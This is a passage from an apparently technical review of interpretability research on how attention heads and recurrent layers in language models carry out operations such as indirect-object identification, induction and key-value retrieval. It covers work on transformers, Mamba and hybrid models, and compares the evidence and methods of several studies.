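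Most signals in these circuits use only one of the head's directions. The circuits are much smaller than those from an earlier version of the method. For IOI in Gemma-2 2B, the average number of connections fell from 7,086 to 215. Removing the signals changed task performance much more than removing random ones, so they affect the model's answers as well as its attention. However, ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal, and the threshold is a rule of thumb.

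### Putting signals into words

Because a direction in a matrix has no label, Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal after reading the 40 passages in which it was strongest. A second language model then judged whether the description fitted 20 of those passages and 20 random ones. They counted a signal as interpretable if the second model accepted the description significantly more often for the strong passages than for the random ones.

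By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. All the signals came from English IOI sentences. The test is easy to pass, since it only separates a real pattern from noise. The judge's median accuracy was 70%, 65% and 60% in the three models, where guessing would give 50%. The same kind of test gives about 76% for sparse autoencoder features. Franco and colleagues call their interpretations suggestive but not conclusive.

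### Head 9.9 with the names in either order

For the main experiment, they traced circuits for 3,000 IOI sentences with 15 different wordings. The right answer was the first name in half of the sentences and the second name in the rest. They compared the circuits by their connections and the directions those connections used, then grouped similar ones.

The circuits in GPT-2 small formed two distinct groups, one for each order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by wording instead. In Gemma-2 2B, neither the order nor the wording separated them clearly.

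Franco and colleagues compared the most typical circuit from each group to find out how the groups differed in GPT-2 small. Many heads received nearly the same signals in both circuits, but head 9.9 received different ones. Its two query signals had a negative cosine similarity, and its two key signals had a cosine similarity close to zero.

When the answer comes second, as in the sentence about Jack and Kelly, four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal whose model-generated label is "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads, writes the matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. When the answer comes first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", this mechanism can't work, and the signals have vaguer labels, such as "structural or sequence-completing token". Such a label would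 fit many tokens, so the mechanism for this order is much less clear.

Head 9.9 therefore keeps its attention role when the names change places, but reads a different signal. "Attend to the name that occurs only once" describes the outcome in both cases but not what the head responds to, which in one case is closer to "attend to the second of the two".

The "second item" signal also helps clarify the pointer that the S-inhibition heads write. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* had found that this pointer encodes whether a name comes before or after "and". But the passages where the signal was strongest include pairs such as "col1, col2" in computer code, the coordinates X and Y, and the proteins IRS-1 and IRS-2. Few of these involve names and some have no "and", so the signal seems to mark second items in general. This is evidence for a fairly abstract operation, although it concerns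 only one signal from one sentence.

The comparison also found the opposite case, in which different heads receive the same signal. Head 3.2 in one circuit reads a signal that closely matches the one head 4.7 reads in the other. If we compared only the heads, we would count this as a difference between the circuits, even though they use similar information.

In Pythia, a small change in wording can alter a circuit. In one sentence the characters "were commuting to the station", so "to" appears twice. Head 4.5 responds to the repeated name both in this sentence and in a similar one without the extra "to". When there are two, the head also acts at the second "to", and Franco and colleagues suggest that it marks this "to" as the one that introduces the answer.

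### Signals in four languages

The comparison of languages used mGPT, a multilingual model, and 800 sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Mostly the same heads and MLP layers were active in all four languages, as in the studies of shared heads, but the signals were only partly the same.

The circuits in mGPT grouped first by the order of the names, then by language. An English circuit therefore tended to be closer to a Spanish one with the same order of names than to an English one with the opposite order. This is good evidence for shared signals, since translation changes nearly every word, while swapping two names only changes their order. But the circuits in Gemma-2 2B grouped by language and not by the order of the names, so the result doesn't hold for multilingual models in general.

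Franco and colleagues also compared the distances between circuits with published measures of how different the languages are. In mGPT, the correlation was 0.83 for differences in syntax and 0.88 for how distantly the languages are related. In Gemma-2 2B the figures were 0.80 and 0.84, while four other measures, such as geographical distance, showed no significant correlation.

Franco and colleagues treat the result as suggestive because four languages make only six pairs. The choice of languages weakens it further. Three pairs combine English with a Romance language, and the other three combine two Romance languages. If the English circuits differed from the rest, that alone could produce a high correlation.

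We also don't know what the language-specific signals contain. They could be separate entries for English and Spanish words, as in a lookup table, or they could reflect grammar, because the Spanish sentences contain an extra pronoun, "le", and the French ones use a two-word verb form, "a donné". In Pythia, one extra "to" changed the circuit. The names also differed between languages. So a head shared between languages may partly read different signals in each, but we can't tell from this experiment whether it performs a different operation.

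### Order and identity in one head

ACC++ finds a direction and then looks for its meaning. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead choose a property first and then look for the directions in which a head matches it.

They used texts that put nine objects in nine boxes and then asked for one of them, for instance "Which box is the jam in?" A model could find the box by the identity of the object (jam) or by its place in the list (the second object). To separate the two, they compared keys that match the query in one property with keys that don't, while keeping the other property the same on average. If $q$ is the head's query vector and $k$ its key vector, the difference is

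$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top} \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top} \mid \text{no match}]$$

Suppose each vector has just two entries, one for order and one for identity, and each entry is 1 or −1 at random. If the order matches, the product of the two order entries is always 1. If it doesn't match, the product is always −1. All the other products average to zero in both cases, so

$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

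Only the order entry remains. In a real head, the singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ shows how many dimensions the property takes up and where they lie.

In Llama-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues found nine heads that attended to the right box at least 30% of the time. In the heads they examined, order usually took up two or three of the 128 dimensions, and identity nine or ten. Swapping either part between the right box's key and another box's key moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect.

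These heads therefore combine a rule that works for any object with a match on the particular object. The order part is more general. Lee and colleagues located it using questions about a single object, and it still worked for questions about other objects. The IOI circuit had a similar mixture of position and token signals. These heads work at the level of both operations and content, because each attention score adds the two parts together.

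Lee and colleagues also examined the filter heads that Sen Sharma and colleagues had described. Each category, such as fruit or animals, took up a single dimension. Swapping these dimensions moved attention, for example from a fruit to an animal, but some attention stayed where it was, so the heads must also use other properties.

In general, the method can find only the properties that someone thought to test. In a small trained model, it also gave the wrong number of dimensions when two properties together needed more dimensions than the head had. The head then squeezed both into overlapping directions.

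### Heads on ordinary text

All of these experiments use one kind of sentence, chosen because it calls for a certain behaviour. A head that looks like a name mover on IOI sentences may do something else on other text. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, a tool that shows where a head attends across a large sample of ordinary text, and used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

One of the heads Luger and colleagues examined performs induction on rhymes, copying what followed the last rhyming word. It attends from "gleam" at the end of a line to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't occurred before. QK attribution showed that a feature for the vowel sound of "gleam" at the end of a line interacts with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit copies the line break, as it would in literal induction. The researchers also found induction heads that match a word with its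 translation or its opposite, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another. These inexact forms of induction are more common in the middle layers, while early induction heads mostly match the exact token.

In such heads, the OV circuit performs an operation that all induction heads share, and the QK circuit determines what counts as a match. The rhyme head is still correctly called an induction head, but a test on repeated random tokens would underestimate what it does.

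Another head does three unrelated things. Earlier work described it as helping to measure line length by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attends from the second token of a long word to the first (from "ability" to "interpret"), and from the last three digits of a year to the "1" in front of them.

The behaviours for words and years look like one operation, since in both the head attends back to the first part of something the tokenizer has split. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs and plotted them along the directions in which they vary most. All three behaviours formed separate clusters, which suggests that the head handles words and years differently. However, the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect attention, and Luger and colleagues use the plot only to generate hypotheses.

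The head's behaviour on years also has an odd limit. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, and the feature pairs found by QK attribution seemed to apply to all of them. But when Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the examples nor the attributions had revealed. A general description can fit every example examined and still be wrong about which inputs the operation applies to.

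### The answer-selection head

The hardest case is one of the heads that Kamath and colleagues studied on multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the option marked as correct. None of the texts that activate it most are multiple-choice questions. It also helps the model give the label in a sentiment classification task and continue a dialogue between two speakers.

The head's OV circuit always copies the content at the attended token. Luger and colleagues describe a common template on the QK side, in which a key feature for "this content is relevant" interacts with a query feature for "about to produce such content". But the features are different each time, and the query feature for multiple choice is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. So the head could be performing one operation, or many that happen to have the same form.

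The two possibilities correspond to different weights. Suppose one key feature means "correct answer" and another means "sentiment label", and they point in perpendicular directions of the residual stream, (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the head's key weights add the two entries, both features become the number 1, so a multiple-choice query matches a sentiment label as strongly as a correct answer. If the key and query weights both keep the entries separate, a multiple-choice query scores 1 with a correct answer and 0 with a sentiment label. The two designs can behave identically on ordinary text, because a multiple-choice query and a sentiment label don't occur together there.

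The head's weights are evidence for the design with one operation. When Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights, the closest features were others that mark relevant content, although these were nearly perpendicular to it in the residual stream. They found the same pattern on the query side. In the head with three behaviours, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

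Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head does one thing, but they aren't fully convinced. They had checked only a handful of features and texts. More seriously, they lacked a description precise enough to test, since "relevant content" could cover almost anything a model might repeat. Any head performs "one operation" if the description is vague enough, so the claim means little here until someone can say which texts would count against it.

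A fourth head, which responds mostly to places, can be described in a more testable way. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each named a country and five cities, four from that country and one foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key weights are applied, the average falls to −0.47, while for foreign cities it is close to zero. The head therefore gives low scores to whatever belongs with the query, and softmax turns these scores into more attention for the item that doesn't belong.

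On ordinary text, this description covered only some of what the head did. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", which does not itself refer to a country. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Substituting the other African countries gave a median of 0.27. The odd-one-out rule held here too, but this was not visible from the tokens because the operand was a feature carried by the word "a".

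### Is the head the right unit?

Researchers disagree about how much importance to give single heads. *HydraHead* (2026) treats them as meaningful functional units, citing the IOI circuit and studies in which models performed almost as well with most of their heads removed. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) objects that giving each head a fixed name hides how heads are related and ignores that one head can do several things. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) adds that removing a head with several functions disrupts all of them.

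Even when a head has several functions, they may not be hard to separate. A head writes in many directions, and as Luger and colleagues point out, it can put unrelated results in different ones, so later components can read them separately. A single neuron writes in only one direction, so its output alone doesn't show which of its meanings is active.

A behaviour may also be spread over several heads. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such behaviours by training a replacement for each attention layer. Each replacement layer for Pythia-160M has about 6,000 small heads instead of 12, with only 64 active at any position. A small head can read only one direction and write only one, but it shares a full-size QK circuit with 63 others.

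Most of what He and colleagues found was familiar, but in smaller pieces. Where the original model has an induction head, the replacement has separate heads for induction on "you", on surnames, on abbreviations and in Italian. The head for "you" draws about equally on two original induction heads. They give two figures for the share of small heads that combine several original ones, about a quarter and about half. Their detailed breakdown supports the higher figure. About half of the small heads need only one original head to account for 90% of their output, a quarter need two, and the rest need three or more.

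The method would split induction into a long list of special cases, one for each word, even if the original head copied every word by the same rule, so the list doesn't prove that induction works that way. A small head that writes only one direction can promote only one thing, such as "you", so copying many words takes many small heads. Luger and colleagues make this objection and suggest that copying may be better understood as a single behaviour with many dimensions. Transcoders have a similar bias when they break a circle of numbers into separate features.

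The replacement became much less accurate when He and colleagues gave its QK circuits fewer dimensions than the original heads had. This is compatible with the ACC++ finding that most signals used a single direction, because ACC++ explains one attention weight in one text, while the replacement has to work for all texts. A head could use one direction at a time and still need all 64 dimensions to handle every text.

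### Dividing the weights instead of the heads

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divided up a model's weights without using heads as units. They trained a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights, then wrote each weight matrix as a sum of pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. They trained the pieces so that any one prediction needs only a few of them and the rest can be switched off in any combination without changing the output much. Of roughly 10,000 pieces in use, about 205 were needed at each position.

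The query matrices of all the heads in a layer form one large matrix, so a piece can extend over several heads. The attention score in head $h$ then becomes a sum over pairs of pieces:

$$s^{h}_{qk} = \sum_{c}\sum_{c'} (x_q \cdot v_c)\; g^{h}_{cc'}\; (v'_{c'} \cdot x_k)$$

Query piece $c$ reads direction $v_c$, and key piece $c'$ reads direction $v'_{c'}$. The strength of the pair in head $h$ is $g^{h}_{cc'}$, which also depends on the distance between the two positions. All the heads in a layer share the directions and differ only in the strengths.

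Bushnaq and colleagues studied four pairs in the second layer.

| Query piece is needed at | Key piece is needed at | The pair makes heads attend to |
|---|---|---|
| nearly every token | nearly every token | the previous few tokens |
| nearly every token | punctuation, line breaks, some common words | the last boundary in the text |
| "is", "seems" and similar verbs | "it" | an earlier "it" |
| "is", "seems" and similar verbs | "there", "here", "it" | an earlier "there", "here" or "it" |

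The top two rows use the same query piece, and so do the bottom two. Parts of an operation can therefore be reused in other operations, which a list of named heads would not show.

Attention to recent tokens is the clearest case of a behaviour shared between heads. One head in the layer looks like a standard previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention one position back. But when Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece in the first row of the table, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing other query pieces had no visible effect. Weak evidence also suggests that these heads move different information, since the directions their OV circuits read overlap about as little as random directions would. If so, the heads share a rule for where to attend but apply it to different operands.

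The pairs in the lower half of the table are tied much more closely to particular words. They help the model recognise phrases such as "it is" and "there are", and act mainly in one head and to a lesser extent in another. They don't amount to a rule of grammar, because a verb often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

These examples don't quite settle whether heads are the wrong unit. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they knew of no confirmed case in a real language model of a behaviour that makes no sense in any single head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. Attention to recent tokens and induction on "you" don't qualify, because each can be recognised in a single head. Both do show that several heads can share an operation, so removing just one head would give a misleading picture.

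The division into pieces is also only approximate. With just the pieces marked as necessary, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after a tenth of its training. If the division were exact, it wouldn't matter which of the unnecessary pieces were left switched on. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the most harmful combination. A short search did fairly little damage to the output, but a longer one broke it completely, so some of the pieces marked as unnecessary must still affect what the model does.

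## The same operation without the same architecture

Nearly all the models described so far move information between positions with softmax attention, so the operations they share might be the ones that attention heads learn easily. Some newer language models use little or no softmax attention. If they find "Sally" by the same steps, the operation doesn't depend on the component where researchers first identified it.

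### Models with a fixed-size memory

A transformer can look back at every earlier position, so it has to store vectors for all of them, and its memory use grows with the text. *State space models*, of which Mamba is the best known, and models with *linear attention* instead summarise the past in a state of fixed size. Both are *recurrent*, which means that they compute each state from the previous one and can't return to the text itself. In Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, the update and the reading are roughly

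$$m_t = a_t\, m_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = m_t^{\top} q_t = \sum_{j \le t} (a_{j+1} \cdots a_t)\,(q_t \cdot k_j)\, v_j$$

The token at position $t$ writes the content $v_t$ into the state $m_t$ under the key $k_t$, and the factor $a_t$ shrinks older entries. The query $q_t$ then retrieves each stored content in proportion to how well its key matches the query. This is close to an attention head without softmax, which is why it is called linear attention.

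Because the state has a fixed size, retrieving one value can also bring back parts of others. Suppose that keys have only two entries, nothing fades, and the state stores 84 for "scallops" under the key (1, 0), 50 for "present" under (0, 1), and 0 for "institute" under (0.6, 0.8). The query (1, 0) then retrieves the vector for 84 at full strength, but also the vector for 0 at strength 0.6. An attention head that multiplied the same scores by 10 before the softmax would give 84 about 98% of the weight. Real states are larger, but keys still have to overlap once a text contains more pairs than the state has dimensions for keys.

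Mamba also has a *short convolution*, which mixes each token with the three before it and passes the result to the state.

A *hybrid* model combines many recurrent layers with a few softmax attention layers. Qwen3.5 has one softmax layer for every three linear-attention layers, and some Granite 4.0 models have four softmax layers out of 40. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that recall over long distances depends mainly on some of the softmax layers, and that recurrent layers can replace most of the other softmax layers with little loss.

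### Matching features and induction circuits

In an early study, *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of similar size, trained on the same data with the same tokenizer. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models and ran the models on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most with its own.

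The best match had an average correlation of 0.74, hardly lower than the 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random starts. Even two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model reached only 0.81, so the change of architecture made little difference to the score. However, the closest matches were mostly features for single tokens, such as a bracket, which any model that reads the same tokens is likely to have. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The matching also compares what the models represent, which gives little evidence about what they do with it.

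The induction circuit is more informative about operations. Wang and colleagues gave Mamba random sequences in which a token A, followed by B, occurs again later. Patching the state of layer 17 just before the second A lowered the logit of B by 8 to 10, while no other layer lowered it by much more than 2. They then traced where the state had got its information. On the Aunt Sally text, the circuit would work like this:

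| | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| What links "Aunt" to "Sally" | a head that attends one position back | the short convolution |
| Where the link is stored | at "Sally" | in the state, at the token after "Sally" |
| What retrieves "Sally" at the second "Aunt" | an induction head | a reading of the state |

Wang and colleagues conclude that both models implement the same induction algorithm. They call Mamba's one-token delay "off by one" and find signs of it in the IOI task too, but don't know its purpose. They acknowledge that they judged the similarity of the circuits by inspection and didn't measure it.

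### Gather and aggregate

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) studies retrieval in much larger models. One of its tests gives the model a dictionary with one entry per line, such as "present:50", "institute:0" and "scallops:84", then asks for the value of "scallops". The pairs are arbitrary, so knowledge from training doesn't help. According to Bick and colleagues, the models find the answer in two steps.

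1. A *gather head* condenses each line into its last token, the line break. The line break after "scallops:84" then carries information about both the word and the number.
2. In a later layer, an *aggregate head* attends from the end of the text to the line breaks, mostly to the one that matches the question, and retrieves what it holds.

They compared Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, with two recurrent models. Falcon-Mamba-7B uses the original Mamba design and Llamba-8B uses Mamba-2. A recurrent model has no attention weights, but calculating how much each position draws on every earlier one gives a comparable pattern for each head. In Falcon-Mamba, a "head" is a single channel, and each layer has 8,192 of them.

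The main ablations used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The model has to answer with a letter, so the task requires finding the right option in the text as well as knowledge of the subject. Bick and colleagues removed layers from the end of each model for as long as its accuracy held up. In the last two remaining layers, they kept only the suspected gather and aggregate heads, and then removed those too.

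| Model | Heads kept (gather + aggregate) | Both kinds | No gather heads | No aggregate heads | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 + 1 | 66% | 24% | 26% | 26% |
| Llamba-8B | 1 + 2 | 59% | 42% | 38% | 30% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 4 + 4 | 52% | 36% | 39% | 25% |

Random guessing gives 25%. Scores hardly changed on benchmarks that test knowledge without asking for a letter, so the ablations didn't damage the models in general.

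The fall from 66% to about 25% overstates how much the intact Llama depends on one head, because the experimenters had already removed any heads that might have compensated. In the full model, with a dictionary of 20 pairs, removing the gather head lowered retrieval from 85.6% to 76%, and removing the aggregate head lowered it to 62%. Even these figures are uncertain, because the same paper's list of the 50 most important heads for this task includes neither head.

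To test whether these heads gather and aggregate, Bick and colleagues restricted which tokens each head could use. Gather heads could use only the tokens within one answer option, and aggregate heads only the last token of each option. They report that all three models remained as accurate as before. A head that relied on information from other tokens would have failed under these restrictions.

The recurrent models do the same thing less precisely. Their gather heads also pick up tokens from outside the option, and their aggregate heads pick up neighbours of the line breaks. These models also spread the operation over more heads. When Bick and colleagues disabled the 20 heads most important for retrieval in the complete models, Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell from 68% to 38%, but Llamba's fell only from 61% to 59%.

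Llamba is weak evidence that different architectures arrive at the same mechanism independently, because its developers trained it to imitate Llama layer by layer. Its gather and aggregate heads are in the same two layers as Llama's, 16 and 17. Falcon-Mamba is better evidence because it wasn't trained to imitate a transformer.

In hybrid models, attention performs the second step. Bick and colleagues prevented nine attention heads in Zamba2-7B, which consists mostly of Mamba-2 layers, from moving any information to the final position. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 64% to 35%, although all the recurrent layers were intact.

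### How many attention heads retrieval needs

If retrieval depends on a few heads, a model should need softmax attention only in those heads. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 heads. They ranked the heads by how much removing each one hurt performance on the dictionary task, kept the top few, and replaced the rest with recurrent heads. They then trained the hybrid to imitate the original model, a process called distillation.

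| Attention heads kept | Dictionary task | Retrieval benchmarks, share of original score | Knowledge benchmarks, share of original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 49% | 101% |
| 5 | 90% | 88% | 100% |
| 10 | 99% | 95% | 101% |
| 20 | 99% | 96% | 102% |

A version of Qwen2.5-1.5B with ten attention heads also kept 96% of the original model's retrieval score. The choice of heads mattered more than their number. Hybrids that kept all 128 heads in four evenly spaced layers of Llama scored between 89% and 98%, depending on the layers chosen.

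With 20 attention heads, Bick and colleagues also shrank the state dimension in the recurrent heads from 64 to 8, and the retrieval score fell only from 96% to 90%. With a dimension of 4 it was still 81%, compared with 49% for the model with a dimension of 64 but no attention heads. This suggests that a purely recurrent model uses much of its state to make up for the missing attention heads.

The recurrent heads still did a little of the retrieval. Removing heads from the hybrid one at a time had a large effect on the dictionary task for 11 of the 20 attention heads and 5 of the 492 recurrent heads. Both models are small, and the heads were ranked on a single artificial task, so larger models or other kinds of retrieval might need more heads.

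### Building the query and looking it up

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) found in *Who Asks, Who Answers* that the recurrent layers in a hybrid determine what the attention layers look for, so they have more to do with retrieval than the distillation results might suggest. The researchers' texts contained eight pairs such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", followed by a question about one of the pairs. Most of the experiments used Qwen3.5-9B.

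They focused on a softmax layer they call the *reader* and the block of three linear-attention layers just before it. They ran the model on two texts with the same dictionary but different questions, then took the block's output at the last token of the first text and inserted it into the run on the second. The model then answered the first text's question in 97–99% of cases, depending on the format. No other block had this effect.

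The inserted output could work by changing either the reader's query or the keys of the dictionary entries. Zeng and colleagues therefore removed the block and recalculated the query and the keys separately. The reader gave the most attention to the right entry in only about half of the texts with the altered query, but in all of them with the altered keys. The linear-attention layers thus build the query, and softmax attention uses it to look up the answer.

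Removing the block altogether reduced the reader's attention to the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model's accuracy in the main format stayed at 100% because later softmax layers compensated. In two smaller hybrids without this backup, accuracy fell to 13% and 0%.

Zeng and colleagues then exchanged these blocks between Qwen3.5, which uses a type of linear attention called Gated DeltaNet, and Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2. They fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' residual streams but didn't change either model's weights.

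| Block from | Inserted into | Accuracy with no block | Accuracy with the other model's block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Granite4.0-1B | 1% | 92% |
| Granite4.0-1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Granite4.0-7B | 0% | 94% |
| Granite4.0-7B | Qwen3.5-9B | 35% | 46% |

The linear maps can't explain the successes, because accuracy was at most 28% when the experimenters switched off the linear attention inside the inserted block and kept everything else. In the last row, they cut off the later layers of Qwen3.5-9B to prevent compensation, so even the intact model would have reached only 75%. The result was probably poor because Granite4.0-7B divides the work between two blocks, and the transplant left out the softmax layer between them. The two largest Qwen3.5 models also spread the work over several blocks, so it isn't always possible to cut out the part that builds the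 query.

The division of labour isn't strict either. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) studied questions that require two lookups. The model reads that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, then has to say where the ball is. In the hybrids they examined most closely, recurrent layers carried "Alice" forward until an attention layer replaced it with "garden". In Nemotron-H, one of these hybrids, attention layers were responsible for 95% of this conversion, although only 4 of the 28 layers that mix information between positions use attention.

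But several recurrent layers follow the last attention layer, and their states also hold the facts. Kale and colleagues replaced these states with ones from a text in which Alice was in the kitchen. In four of the seven hybrids they tested, this made "kitchen" more likely relative to "garden", by a factor of 2.7 in Nemotron-H and by less in the other three. The answer usually didn't change, because attention had already made "garden" much more likely. Still, the recurrent layers in these four models looked up Alice's location themselves, without softmax attention and after the last layer that uses it.

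### Is the shared description too loose?

These results suggest that Falcon-Mamba and Llama share an algorithm rather than a component. Both retrieve facts from a text by gathering and aggregating, but Falcon-Mamba does so without any softmax attention. This is the loosest of the four senses of "the same operation", since no head or signal has to match. Separately trained transformers can also share an algorithm in this sense, but they have the same kinds of parts.

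The match may come from the wording. Any system that answers the question about scallops has to connect "scallops" with 84 and find that connection when asked, so "gather, then aggregate" might be true of every solution. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) show how much can depend on the operation's definition. They trained small two-layer models on sequences such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the next token should be 3. To see where each model stored the link between C and 3, they replaced the first C with another token and then restored the original activations between the two layers, one position at a time.

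In transformers, restoring the position of the 3 brought back the right answer, so the first layer had labelled the 3 with its key, as in textbook induction. In Mamba, only restoring the final C helped, because the first layer had already done the whole lookup, so by this test Mamba doesn't use induction.

Arora and colleagues then looked inside that layer. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task, the short convolution moved information about the key to the token after the 3, the same delay that Wang and colleagues had found. The state handled only the retrieval. Arora and colleagues concluded that Mamba does use induction, if induction means linking a key to its value and later retrieving the value. The two verdicts on Mamba differed only in how closely the model was examined and how much the definition of induction required.

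The stricter definition is also more informative about performance. The table gives the average probability of the right answer with 32 pairs in the text for models of different widths. Based, a third architecture, alternates short convolutions with linear attention.

| Model | Where it stores the link | Width 32 | Width 64 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | at the value | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
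| Based | at the value | 92% | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| Mamba | inside one layer | 74% | 79% | 90% |

The Based architecture has no softmax attention, yet it uses induction in the strict sense and does almost as well as the transformer. So even induction in this narrow sense doesn't require softmax. Arora and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the one-layer method has a lower capacity than two-layer induction. That fits these results, though the architectures also differ in other ways.

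The method a model learns also depends on the task. When the key and its value could be several tokens apart, Mamba did at least as well as every other architecture. Mamba without its short convolution failed on the original task but still learned this one, using two-layer induction like a transformer.

Bick and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the small models and artificial data that Arora and colleagues used. That may be part of the reason, but the two groups also asked different questions. Arora and colleagues tested in which layer and at which token a model makes the link, while Bick and colleagues tested whether a model could still answer when its heads were allowed only to gather and aggregate.

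The looser description, "store the value under its key, then find it by the key", is a substantive claim because a model could work in at least one other way. It could store the position of the relevant fact, such as the third line, and fetch whatever is there without using the key. Kale and colleagues tested for this by rearranging the lines so that the key and the line number pointed to different places. In the recurrent layers after the last attention layer, the answer followed the key more than the line number, by a factor of 1.9 in Nemotron-H and 1.4 in a Granite model. The exchange of blocks between Qwen3.5 and Granite could also have failed, and in one of the four cases it largely did.

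The shared operation doesn't cover everything hybrid models do. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) sorted models' predictions by whether they had found an item by its position, by the item paired with it, or by a direct pointer to the item itself. Among the small hybrids, Qwen3.5-4B fell within the range of ordinary transformers, but in RecurrentGemma 2B and a Granite model, nearly half of the predictions fitted none of the three. Those two models may retrieve items in another way, or the result may just reflect their small size.

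The recurrent lookup also works better with some operands than with others. In Nemotron-H, the layers after the last attention layer could look up places such as "kitchen" but not room numbers, even when each number was a single token. Architecture alone doesn't explain which models can do this lookup. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 showed the effect, but the 12B model it was pruned and distilled from did not.

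The shared algorithm explains well which entry a model selects, and it correctly predicted the result of most transplants between architectures. It doesn't explain why Mamba's accuracy rises with its width on a task that a transformer of width 32 already solves perfectly. This is probably because entries overlap in Mamba's fixed-size state but stay separate in a transformer's memory, and a description that covers both architectures has to leave this difference out.

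## Experiments that could separate the two levels

The description "gather, then aggregate" fits both Falcon-Mamba and Llama partly because it is so general. To find out whether a model applies one operation or uses a separate entry for each operand, researchers need experiments in which the two accounts predict different results, and there are at least four.

| Experiment | One entry per operand predicts | One shared operation predicts |
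|---|---|---|
| Change operation and operand together | an effect that depends on the particular pair | an effect that follows from the two separate changes |
| Move a signal into another language | little effect | the same effect as in the original language |
| Try new operands | failure, or answers borrowed from similar operands | success wherever the operation applies |
| Write out the mechanism | a description that grows with every operand | a description that stays short |

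### Crossed swaps

The antonym swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku changed the operation or the operand, but never both. A crossed design adds the missing run and compares it with the other two. If Δ is the change in some measurement relative to the original run, the interaction is

$$I = \Delta(\text{both}) - \Delta(\text{operation}) - \Delta(\text{operand})$$

Suppose a model is translating "dog" into German. Experimenters patch in "translate into Italian", "cat", or both, and record the logit of "gatto", the Italian word for cat.

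| Run | Logit in model A | Logit in model B |
|---|---|---|
| original | 2 | 2 |
| Italian instead of German | 5 | 5 |
| cat instead of dog | 6 | 6 |
| both changes | 9 | 14 |

In model A, the changes are 3, 4 and 7, so $I = 7 - 3 - 4 = 0$. One part of the model makes Italian words more likely, another makes words for cats more likely, and their effects add together. In model B, $I = 12 - 3 - 4 = 5$, so some part of the model responds to the combination, perhaps an entry for "cat in Italian". With 1,000 meanings and 20 languages, a model like A needs only 1,020 separate contributions, while a table of pairs needs 20,000 entries.

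An interaction near zero is therefore good evidence against a table of pairs, at least for the operands tested. A large interaction is harder to interpret, because non-linear steps can produce one even when the parts are separate. Suppose that "gatto" in model A starts 7 logits below a single competitor whose logit stays fixed, and that the two changes raise its logit by 3 and 4. Its probability is 0.1% in the original run, 1.8% and 4.7% after the single changes, and 50% after both. Measured in probabilities, the interaction is about 44 percentage points, although the effects on the logit add exactly. A neuron that becomes active only when its total input passes a threshold has a similar effect inside the model.

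Some operations interact with their operands by definition. If "small" is −1 and "large" is 1, a general rule could find antonyms by multiplying the operand by −1 and synonyms by multiplying it by 1. The antonym of "small" is then 1. Changing either the operation or the operand gives −1, and changing both gives 1 again. The interaction is $0 + 2 + 2 = 4$, the same number that a table with four entries would produce.

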